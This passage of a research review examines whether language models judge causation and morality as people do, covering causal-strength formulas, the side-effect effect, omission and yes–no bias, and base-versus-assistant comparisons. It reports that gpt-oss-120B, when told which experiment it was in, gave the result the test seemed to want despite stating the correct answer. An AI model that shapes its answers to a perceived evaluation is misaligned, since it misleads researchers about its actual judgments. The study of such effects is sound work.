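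The main objection to inferring strong equivalence from matching answers is that many procedures compute the same function, like the two ways of adding up a list. To judge Billy, a model could compare the morning with and without him, or it could look up how people judged the most similar stories it has seen and adjust for the differences. If both procedures were good enough, they would give the same verdicts.

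A defender of shared processing can reply that training probably favours some procedures over others, but the procedure easiest for a language model to learn may not be the one people use. Pylyshyn looked beyond outputs to the number of steps each input requires. If two systems run the same algorithm, inputs that need more steps in one should also need more in the other.

The objection is also limited to matching answers, which don't show whether the two systems use the same procedure. Clearly different answers are evidence against a shared procedure, provided both systems understood the story in the same way.

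### How people might decide whether Billy caused the alarm

The objection affects the best-developed theories of how people judge Billy. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed that people imagine other ways the morning could have gone, and imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. "Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

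Let *p* be the probability that someone who imagines the morning again imagines Billy coming in, and let *q* be the same probability for Suzy. On this account, judging Billy works as follows:

1. The person imagines Billy either staying away (with probability 1 − p) or coming in (with probability p).
2. If they imagine him staying away, they keep Suzy where she was and check whether the alarm would have stayed silent. This tests whether Billy was necessary.
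3. If they imagine him coming in, they imagine Suzy's morning again too, and check whether the alarm would have gone off. This tests whether Billy was sufficient.
4. They repeat this a number of times. The share of checks that come out positive is the strength of Billy as a cause.

With many repetitions, the strength approaches

strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

When the detector needs two people, the alarm never sounds without Billy, so necessity is 1. Billy's presence sets off the alarm only if Suzy comes too, so sufficiency is q. The strength is then 1 − p + pq.

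Now suppose one person is enough to set off the detector. Suzy was there anyway, so necessity is 0, and Billy would have set it off alone, so sufficiency is 1. The strength is therefore p.

Telling Billy to stay away makes his arrival less normal, which lowers p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while q stays at 0.9, the strength rises from 0.91 to 0.97 when the detector needs two people, and falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when one person is enough. So breaking the rule should make Billy more of a cause in the first case and less of a cause in the second.

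Earlier studies had found the rise. The fall was a new prediction, and Icard and colleagues tested it with four stories, including the one about the motion detector. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the rule or the mechanism, 426 participants remained. Each rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

| | Billy follows the rule | Billy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
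| Both people needed: formula | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Both people needed: people's average rating | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| One person enough: formula | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| One person enough: people's average rating | 4.18 | 3.25 |

Both changes were in the predicted direction. Theories that say people call Billy a cause because they blame him have trouble explaining the fall, since he breaks the same rule in both versions.

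The formula predicts the sizes of these changes less well than their directions. In the formula, the rise is always 1 − q times as large as the fall, so it can never be larger, but people's ratings rose by 2.24 points and fell by only 0.93. Ratings may not be proportional to strength, or blame may add to Billy's rating whenever he breaks a rule, which would enlarge the rise and shrink the fall. Icard and colleagues claim only to predict the directions, and they allow that blame may also play a part. In a further experiment, they used events that were unlikely rather than forbidden, and the rise (1.00) and the fall (0.78) were closer in size. This would be expected if blame had added to the earlier ratings, although the stories were also different.

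### Other formulas with the same main predictions

Even a perfect fit would not show that people imagine alternatives in this way. Icard and colleagues did not test the sampling process directly, and they say its parts are separable. For example, people might combine necessity and sufficiency without sampling anything.

Quillien (2020) developed a different formula that also explains why normality affects causal judgments, and reports that it outperformed other known models on a detailed set of human ratings. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) compares Quillien's model and another alternative, SAMPLE, with the one by Icard and colleagues. For stories in which both people are needed, all three predict that Billy is more of a cause if he breaks a rule and less of one if Suzy does. Quillien's predictions for these stories are always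 the square root of SAMPLE's. Taking a square root doesn't change which of two numbers is larger, so an experiment that only measures which version gets the higher rating can't distinguish these two models.

Gill and colleagues therefore looked for a finer pattern. In the formula 1 − p + pq, lowering p by some amount raises the strength by that amount times 1 − q. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the strength rises by 0.06 when q is 0.9 but by 0.42 when q is 0.3. So Billy's rating should rise more when he breaks a rule if Suzy has broken one too. The two rival models predict this only under particular assumptions about how normal each person's action is.

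In one of the new stories, a library has two copies of a popular book. Sam either borrows one properly or slips it into his bag because he owes late fees, and Brook does one or the other with the second copy. For this and four other stories, 1,000 people rated how much Sam had caused the outcome. Breaking the rule increased Sam's rating by 2.30 points when Brook had followed it and by 2.75 points when Brook had broken it too. The pattern was the same when another 3,000 people rated stories about wires and organs that worked properly or didn't.

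The difference between 2.30 and 2.75 is real but small, and much smaller than one would expect from the illustrative values of p and q. It favours the formula by Icard and colleagues, but researchers have not yet established which procedure people use. This is a serious problem for any claim that a model and people are strongly equivalent here.

### Four models and the motion detector

Almeida and colleagues gave the four stories by Icard and colleagues to the same 2023 models they had tested on the chairman story. When the outcome required both people, all four models rated Billy as more of a cause if he broke the rule, although the confidence interval for Claude 2.1's increase included zero. When one person was enough, the direction of the change differed between models.

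| | Effect of breaking the rule when one person is enough (Cohen's d) | Correlation with people's averages across all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | About −0.47 | |
| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 | −0.33 | 0.40 |

The human figure comes from the averages and standard deviations that Icard and colleagues report. Claude 2.1's effect was almost the same size as the human effect and Llama 2's was a little smaller, while GPT-4 and Gemini Pro showed clear effects in the opposite direction.

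However, GPT-4 was the only model whose averages correlated significantly with people's. This correlation seems to come from the stories that needed two people, where rule-breaking raises both people's and models' ratings. GPT-4 also answered exactly 4 whenever nobody broke a rule, whereas people rated Billy higher in those stories when one person was enough (4.18) than when both were needed (3.37). A researcher who looked only at the correlations would have picked GPT-4, even though it got the most informative prediction wrong.

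The matches by Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 are uncertain, because both confidence intervals include zero. Each model gave 100 answers, or about 25 for each combination of rule and detector. With groups of that size, an effect as small as the human one would miss significance more than half the time. More runs would narrow the intervals, but the results would still rely on four published stories.

If the match held up, it would support the claim that Claude 2.1 computes roughly the human function for stories about two people and a simple mechanism. The claim would have to be limited to the effect of breaking the rule, because Claude 2.1's average ratings didn't track people's across the 16 versions. The match would not show that the model imagines Billy staying at home, since even the evidence from people doesn't establish that people do.

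The failures by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro are more informative. In Icard and colleagues' formula, Billy's strength is just p when one person is enough, so breaking the rule could increase it only if the model found forbidden actions more normal than permitted ones, which seems unlikely. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the two models may moralise causation more than people do, be less sensitive to how the actions combine, or reason differently about the two kinds of story.

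If GPT-4 failed to recognize that one person was enough to set off the alarm, it could still share the human procedure but have applied it to the wrong facts. Icard and colleagues excluded 54 people for errors of this kind, so a fair comparison would require first asking the model whether the alarm would have gone off without Billy. If it answered yes and still rated him as more of a cause when he broke the rule, that would count against a shared procedure. Its ratings would then resemble those of someone who calls Billy a cause because they blame him, an explanation that the human data made less plausible for people.

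### Where the three readings conflict

The text-statistics reading is partly a claim about training, and the modest version of the shared-processing reading is a claim about the function the trained model computes, so both can be true. None of the three readings depends on a claim about the implementation level.

The readings do conflict about which function the model computes. On the modest shared-processing reading, the crossing pattern should appear in any story with the same structure. If the model relies on word association, it should rate rule-breakers as stronger causes in both kinds of story, because the two versions are worded almost identically and "not allowed" is equally close to "caused" in each. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro fit this prediction better than Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 do. On the test-response reading, the function also takes as input any cue that the story comes from an experiment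 or that one answer is more respectable. A model that tends to give the approved answer might also blame Billy in both versions. A model that recognised the stories, which had been in print since at least 2017, could reproduce the crossing pattern from memory.

The two readings also conflict about procedure, but less than they first appear to. A model could work out what people would say about Billy by following the same steps people do, then give that answer because it expects the researcher to want it. Both readings would then be partly right, the shared-processing reading about how the model reached the verdict and the test-response reading about why it gave that verdict rather than another.

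The formula suggests a way to test these steps. Before asking for a rating, a researcher could have the model describe how the morning would have gone if Billy had stayed at home. If the model judges Billy by imagining alternatives, this should act like a lower value of p, raising his rating when both people are needed and lowering it when one is enough. A model that relied on word association would not be expected to shift in opposite directions. People would need to do the same task, because the prediction could fail for them too if the formula is wrong about sampling.

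## Whether effects survive unfamiliar vignettes and unlabelled tests

The chairman and motion detector stories have been in print for years, which makes it hard to tell the three readings apart. Researchers have tried to separate them by writing stories the model can't have seen and by hiding the fact that the prompt is an experiment, though more often with other psychological effects than with moral ones.

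### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues wanted new scenarios that looked almost identical to familiar ones. One of their 30 scenarios describes someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When they changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully", people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81.

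The human ratings came from 374 people in the United States, who each rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. Four models rated both sets, ten times each.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
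| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

People's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54. Using the original ratings to predict people's ratings of the reworded scenarios would therefore have worked as well as using GPT-4o-mini. Llama and Centaur did a little better, but with only 30 scenarios the difference could be due to chance. Centaur's extra training on millions of human choices made almost no difference here.

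The fall in correlation somewhat overstates the problem. The original correlations were high partly because the scenarios were split between good and bad deeds. The rewording removed much of that split, leaving many of people's average ratings close to zero. The last column of the table avoids this difficulty and shows that people changed their ratings about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini did, and nearly twice as much as Llama and Centaur.

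Some of the edits look like typing errors, but people and models were both told that strange wording was not a mistake. Other reworded scenarios are quite ordinary. GPT-4o-mini gave −3.80 to a person who took a shortcut in a marathon to win and −3.90 to a person who ran on the course to win. People rated the second person at 1.22. The model's ratings did reflect some changes of meaning. When a person set traps for rats instead of stray cats, its rating rose by 2.37 points, compared with 4.02 for people.

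The prompts also contained example scenarios with ratings, which may have encouraged the models to match each new sentence to a familiar one. Better prompts might help. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), Lutz and colleagues found that some models could approximate the distribution of people's answers to a range of social science tasks when the prompts were carefully written and matched the participants' demographics.

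These results fit the argument that models generalise by wording, at least for models from 2025 and earlier. But Schröder and colleagues asked for ratings of single deeds and did not test whether a contrast such as harm versus help survives in a new story.

### Telling the model which experiment it is in

Bose built a benchmark called PsyAgentBench to separate a model's knowledge of an experiment from its behaviour in one. He ran each experiment with the textbook materials and with invented materials that had the same structure. For each set of materials, he either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task. He also varied whether the prompt gave the model a personality.

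One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people say which of several lines matches a reference line. The answer is obvious, but actors posing as participants all give the same wrong answer first, and people go along with them on about 37% of trials. In Bose's version, the model read the wrong answers of five scripted participants before giving its own. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of made-up symbols. The table shows how often each model conformed when the prompt gave it no personality, with 120 trials per condition.

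| Model | Textbook, unlabelled | Textbook, labelled | Invented, unlabelled | Invented, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

The label changed almost nothing for the two Llama models. gpt-oss-120B never conformed without the label, but with it conformed more than twice as often as people do on the textbook task. In some labelled trials it stated the correct answer and then went along with the group, so it had not just misjudged the lines. It seems to have given the result that the experiment appeared to call for. However, the label contained the word "conformity", which the model might have treated as an instruction to conform.

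The invented materials were most informative when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials using the textbook materials but only 3.8% of trials using invented ones, as one would expect if it was recalling Asch's experiment. gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so its behaviour depended much less on the familiar materials.

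Bose also tested framing, where people prefer a sure option to a gamble more often when the outcomes are described as gains than as losses. The difference in people is about 50 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, without the label, it was 2 points on both the textbook scenario and an invented one. With the label, it was 62 points on the textbook scenario and 79 on the invented one. Bose rules out that the model had merely memorised the textbook percentages, because the effect should then have been smaller on the invented scenario. He doesn't rule out that the model had learned in general how people respond to framing and acted accordingly.

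Naming the experiment made little difference in a test of anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when the question was about a known fact, but practically repeated it when the question was about an invented quantity. The model had no other information about the invented quantity, so relying on the number may have been reasonable. Invented materials can therefore remove knowledge that a judgment depends on, as well as the memorised answer.

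Bose released 41,904 trials, including two further experiments that did not transfer to models in a usable form, but the data cover few cases. Bose worked alone, ran four of the five completed experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, and used one fixed scenario for each textbook or invented version. None of the experiments uses a moral-judgment vignette, although one asks the model to divide points between its own group and another. gpt-oss-120B often refused to do this, and naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14% to 24% on the textbook version but lowered it from 19% to 10% on the invented one. The remaining answers are hard to compare because refusals filtered each sample differently. A study of blame could have the same problem if a model refuses to judge the harmful version of a story more often than the helpful one.

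### Rewritten side-effect stories

The closest test of a moral vignette comes from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, who rebuilt 12 classic studies so that models could take part in them. One was Knobe's, including the story about the lieutenant, in which 77% of people said that the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in danger and 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it. The researchers scored how far model and human data support the same conclusion. For each group, they calculated how many times more probable the data would be if the effect existed than if it didn't. This number, Λ, gives a probability that the effect is real:

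π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

score = π_human · π_model + (1 − π_human) · (1 − π_model)

Knobe's data leave little doubt about the effect in people, so π_human is close to 1 and the score is close to π_model. A model that always answers "yes" in the harm case and "no" in the help case will score about as well as one that reproduces the human percentages. So the score shows whether the effect is present, but not whether it is as large as it is in people.

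Four models completed three versions of the study. They scored 0.968 on average with the original materials, 0.924 with a paraphrase that kept every person, quantity and answer option, and 0.916 with a version that replaced names with generic descriptions. The average over all ten models and 12 studies was 0.397. Models therefore show the side-effect effect unusually easily, and it doesn't depend on Knobe's exact wording. But the rewritten versions kept the setting and the plot, and there was little to replace in Knobe's story because his chairman has no name. A model could have passed both tests by recalling the gist of the story.

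Liu and colleagues also asked two models where the study came from. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it in every run and gpt-oss-120B in 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly, with scores of 0.998 and 0.997. In a trust game, where one player sends money that the researcher triples and the other decides how much to return, the models identified the study in 95% and 65% of runs, respectively, but scored only 0.293 and 0.353. Naming a study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result.

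gpt-oss-120B appears in both Bose's work and this study. It conformed only when the prompt named Asch's experiment, but it showed the side-effect effect although none of the prompt designs named Knobe's, though some of them said that the model was in a psychology experiment. Conforming means giving an answer that is obviously wrong, so it may take more prompting than calling a harm intentional, which fits what people say anyway.

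### New stories about acting and not acting

There is more new material on omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection as pairs. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer with the car, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting to be asked, and the question is whether the driver will ask. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop them.

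Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who opposes killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times means choosing not to act, whatever the default outcome, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

They ran 218 such pairs on eight models. Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to both questions in 55% of pairs and "yes" to both in 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both in 6% and "yes" to both in 23%. Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered "no" to both in 6% to 25% of pairs. A model that answered at random would say "no" to both in 25% of pairs and "yes" to both in another 25%, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either alone. In each of three families of open models, the larger model answered "no" to both less often.

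*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used the MoralChoice dilemmas partly because they are less familiar than the trolley stories. Newer models may have seen the original 2023 collection, but the paired versions are recent.

I think three things limit what the study shows about omission bias:

- "No" always means doing nothing, so the results don't separate omission bias from yes–no bias, which is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. Researchers could separate them by adding a question to which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"
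- Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which a model disagreed with itself when it argued from different ethical theories. The average rate of double "no" was about 30% on these pairs, compared with 17% on pairs drawn at random from the full set. The selected pairs are useful for comparing models but overstate how common the pattern is.
- No people answered the questions. Earlier work by Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in models than in people on 13 pairs of stories taken from human studies. On the new dilemmas, nobody can say whether the larger models are closer to people than the smaller ones or further away.

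How a question is asked also matters. In Lee and colleagues' study, models gave a double "no" less often on average when they stated a general moral principle before answering, and more often when they gave a tentative answer first. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models on everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models kept most of their verdicts when small details of the text changed, but often switched when the point of view changed. Instructions and answer formats also affected whom the models blamed. A comparison between labelled and unlabelled prompts should therefore keep the format identical.

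No study yet seems to have used new plots and hidden labels to test models on stories that vary intention and outcome separately, as Cushman's do. Some of the rewordings by Schröder and colleagues come close, since changing "to shame him" to "to shave him" alters what the person meant to do. But none varies whether the harm happened while keeping the intention the same.

### The chairman story in four versions

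Bose's design would suit the chairman story well. A researcher would need two opening lines:

- **Labelled:** "You are a participant in a replication of Knobe's experiment on the side-effect effect."
- **Unlabelled:** "You answer short questions about passages of text."

They would also need two stories, each with a bad and a good ending. The good ending is in brackets.

- **Textbook:** A vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and will also harm [help] the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profit. The company starts the program, and it harms [helps] the environment. Did the chairman intentionally harm [help] the environment?
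- **Invented:** An assistant tells a beekeeper that honey sells for more in the next valley, and that moving the hives there will also drive out [bring back] the valley's wild bumblebees. She answers that she doesn't care about bumblebees and just wants the better price. She moves the hives, and the bumblebees disappear [return]. Did the beekeeper intentionally drive out [bring back] the bumblebees?

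The textbook condition would use Knobe's exact wording. Combining the openings with the stories gives four cells, each with a bad and a good ending, for eight prompts in total. The result for each cell is the percentage of "yes" answers to the bad ending minus the percentage to the good one. In people, this difference is 59 points for the chairman. Getting the figure for the beekeeper would require testing a new group of people.

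The table needs two columns for the text-statistics reading, because we would predict different results from a model that had memorised a finding than from one that had learned an abstract regularity in how people assign blame.

| Cell | Shared processing | Text statistics: memorised result | Text statistics: abstract regularity | Test response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook story, labelled | Gap close to the human one | Gap, possibly exaggerated | Gap close to the human one | Large gap |
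| Textbook story, unlabelled | Same gap | Gap, if the story alone is enough for recall | Same gap | Smaller gap, unless the model recognises the story |
| Invented story, labelled | Gap close to that of the new human group | Little or no gap | Gap close to that of the new human group | Large gap |
| Invented story, unlabelled | Same gap | Little or no gap | Same gap | Little or no gap, unless the story looks like a test |

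Word association would lead to roughly the same predictions as memorisation here, because the beekeeper story contains neither "harm" nor "help".

The label comparison is most useful if removing the label removes the gap, as happened with conformity in gpt-oss-120B. If the gap stays, the model may have recognised the experiment from the story itself. Bose suggests another test, which he hasn't yet run, where the prompt gives the wrong label. In the chairman story, it could claim that people usually call *helpful* side effects more intentional. A model that tries to produce the expected result should then show a smaller or reversed gap, unless it remembers the real finding and follows that instead. A model that judges the story should give about the same answers as before.

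### Why new content leaves two explanations standing

If a model showed a human-sized gap on the unlabelled beekeeper story, that would be strong evidence against memorisation, because a remembered verdict belongs to a particular story. An abstract regularity could still produce the gap, since it would apply to bumblebees as easily as to the environment.

Suppose that memorisation, an abstract regularity and shared processing seem equally likely before the test, and that a human-sized gap has a 5% chance of appearing under memorisation and an 80% chance under each of the others. By Bayes' theorem, observing the gap lowers the probability of memorisation from 33% to about 3% and raises the other two to about 48% each. Any number of further stories of the same kind would leave those two equally likely. The percentages are illustrative, but a result can't distinguish between two explanations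 that predict it equally strongly.

The test-response reading is also harder to rule out than memorisation, because a model might recognise the beekeeper story as a psychology vignette. Under the alternatives criterion, its human-like answers would be uninformative if other models could predict them.

To tell whether a model has learned an abstract regularity from text or processes moral stories as people do, researchers need stories on which people's judgments differ from what published writing would suggest, as they seem to for consent. A match with people's judgments on such stories would be hard to explain by regularities of text alone, at least if the model's later training had not taught it those judgments.

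## Whether effects come from pretraining or from later training

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can help show which stage of training a moral effect comes from. Two groups have made this comparison, one for omission bias and the other for the side-effect effect. Both found a clear effect in the assistant and little or none in the base model. These results suggest that post-training creates the effects, but a base model might also show little or no effect because it isn't really answering the question.

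### Omission bias in chat models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States and to several chat models. The prompts asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Newer models have since replaced all four.

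Thirteen of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good, in cases such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule, so respect for rules doesn't explain their caution.

The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, for example during a drought when everyone should save water. The models were more altruistic than people, but much of the difference seems to come from the same preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others.

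### A habit of answering "no"

Cheung and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 474 people (490 according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*) to test whether rewording a question changed the answers. Most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, although GPT-4o was an exception, according to the preprint. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points in people, according to 404 Media, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

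This yes–no bias is easy to confuse with omission bias. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate needs help, or you are already helping her when the call is about to start. The table shows how a model with only one of the two biases would answer four questions about these situations.

| Situation | Question | Only yes–no bias | Only omission bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help her? | No, so you stay on the call | No, so you stay on the call |
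| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No, so you help her | Yes, so you stay on the call |
| Helping her | Do you leave her to join the call? | No, so you help her | No, so you help her |
| Helping her | Do you stay with her? | No, so you join the call | Yes, so you help her |

Both models give the same answers to the two questions about leaving, which resemble the pairs by Lee and colleagues. Only the questions about staying distinguish the two biases.

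Yes–no bias can itself have several causes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, asking both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. The apparent bias, d, is a difference between two probabilities:

d = P(endorses the course, when that takes a "yes") − P(endorses the course, when that takes a "no")

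A model with consistent views has a d of zero, and one that always answers "no" has a d of −1. Huang measured d with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first, then split it into two parts:

word = ½ (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)

position = ½ (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off, d was −0.91 when "yes" came first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. By the same formulas, d would be about −0.49 with "no" first, so swapping the two words in the prompt would remove nearly half of the apparent bias. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed no reliable preference for affirming or denying what the question asked. It seems to have favoured the word "no" and the last option on the list, rather than rejection in general.

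GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, showed the reverse. Its d was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an ordinary yes–no check would not have revealed a problem. With neutral labels, however, it had a preference of +0.42 for affirming whatever the question asked about, whether approval or opposition.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model classified. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas. The models therefore had fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, and the yes/no format distorted them. This matters when comparing a base model with its assistant, because post-training might change how a model uses the format more than how it judges the case.

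### Three versions of Llama

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that these biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

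Centaur is a partial control. Its training had already covered this kind of format, yet it didn't show the strong biases of the chat version, so further training doesn't automatically produce them. But Centaur had learned from people, who show little yes–no bias, so its training might also have removed a bias that was present but not visible in the base model. Centaur could also have an omission bias of the size found in people without showing a strong bias.

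The comparison covers one family of models, and results within that family vary with size. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 favoured the same outcome both times in 84% of Lee and colleagues' pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter version did so in 46%.

### The side-effect effect before and after post-training

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli studied the side-effect effect in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 80 short scenarios from earlier work by Ngo and colleagues, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. They asked the models to rate whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

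The main experiment compared the base and assistant versions of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each version rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in the study by Ngo and colleagues. The sampling temperature varied at random between 0.85 and 1.15. The researchers averaged the ratings over the 40 scenarios of each kind within a run, then over the runs:

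gap = μ_harm − μ_help, where μ = (1/283) Σₜ (1/40) Σₓ rating(x, t)

Here *x* stands for a scenario and *t* for a run. The table also includes three models of other sizes that went through the same procedure. The human figures come from a different study by Zucchelli and colleagues, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

| Rater | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Assistant: harm | Assistant: help | Assistant: gap |
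|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

People rated the harmful side effects at 7.62 and the beneficial ones at 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Gemma 2 2B has the gap closest to this, while the largest Gemma's is almost twice as large as the human one. The human figure is a rough guide because it comes from so few people and only a quarter of the scenarios. The contrast between base models and assistants is much clearer, because each of the six assistants has a far larger gap than its base model.

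Post-training separated the two kinds of scenario, but it also raised the ratings for beneficial side effects in every model except the largest Gemma. The assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B rated these above 6, while people rated them 4.47. Part of the change may therefore come from a general tendency to give higher numbers, or to agree that people do things intentionally.

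### Layer patching, step by step

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the assistants. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer reads the model's current internal state, which is a long list of numbers for each token, and adds something to it. Activation patching replaces part of this state in one run with the corresponding part from another run, then checks whether the answer changes. In this case, the replacement came from the base model:

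1. Choose a layer and run a scenario through the base model, saving its state after that layer.
2. Run the same scenario in the assistant, but put the saved state in place of the assistant's own state at that point.
3. Let the assistant's remaining layers finish the calculation and produce a rating.
4. Repeat this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap between harm and help.
5. Start again with the next layer, until every layer has had its turn.

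This works because a base model and its assistant have the same layers and divide text into the same tokens. Patching a single layer reduced the gap, at best, to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. To check general ability, the researchers patched layer 11 in Llama, layer 15 in Mistral and layer 19 in Gemma, which were among the most central layers where patching left little of the gap. Average accuracy on four standard tests fell by about 1.5 percentage points or less.

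Raimondi and colleagues conclude that post-training puts the effect in a small set of middle and late layers. The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. As their algorithm is written, the later layers receive only the replaced state, so patching layer 15 produces a hybrid of the base model's first 15 layers and the assistant's remaining ones. This hybrid shows no gap, which means that changes somewhere in the first 15 layers were necessary for the effect, but they could be in any of those layers. Patching the last layer would leave almost nothing of the assistant, so the gap should be close to the base model's.

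On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all three patched models scored closer to their base models than to the unpatched assistants. Mistral's assistant scored 53.4%, for example, while the patched version scored 59.3% and the base model 59.5%. The patch seems to have undone much of the post-training along with the side-effect effect.

The researchers also compared the average internal state for harmful scenarios with the average for beneficial ones at each layer. In the base models the two averages were nearly the same at every layer, but in the assistants they differed most in the middle and late layers. This is more direct evidence that those layers are where the assistants distinguish harmful from beneficial scenarios, though that difference may not be what produces the ratings.

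A stricter test would replace only what one layer adds to the state, or put the assistant's state into the base model to see whether a gap appears. The results would also need to include the two average ratings after patching, because a gap of exactly zero could mean either that the model judges harm and help alike or that it gives the same number to every scenario.

### Why a base model may show nothing

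A base model asked for a number from 0 to 10 can produce one without considering Bill's gadget. The spread of the ratings suggests that this may be a problem. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average rating of the 40 harmful scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.62 between runs. If the ratings within a run were independent, a single rating would have a standard deviation of about 0.62 × √40, or 3.9, compared with 3.2 for whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 10. The true figure may be lower than 3.9, because changes in temperature could have shifted all the ratings in a run together, but the model's answers were clearly not steady.

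Random answers would shrink the measured effect without removing it. Suppose the base model responds to the story in 15% of its replies and otherwise produces a number unrelated to it. If its gap in those 15% is 1.60, the same as the assistant's, the measured gap will be 0.24, which is what Raimondi and colleagues found. Nothing in their data shows that this happened, and the same numbers would result if the base model had only a slight tendency and post-training strengthened it.

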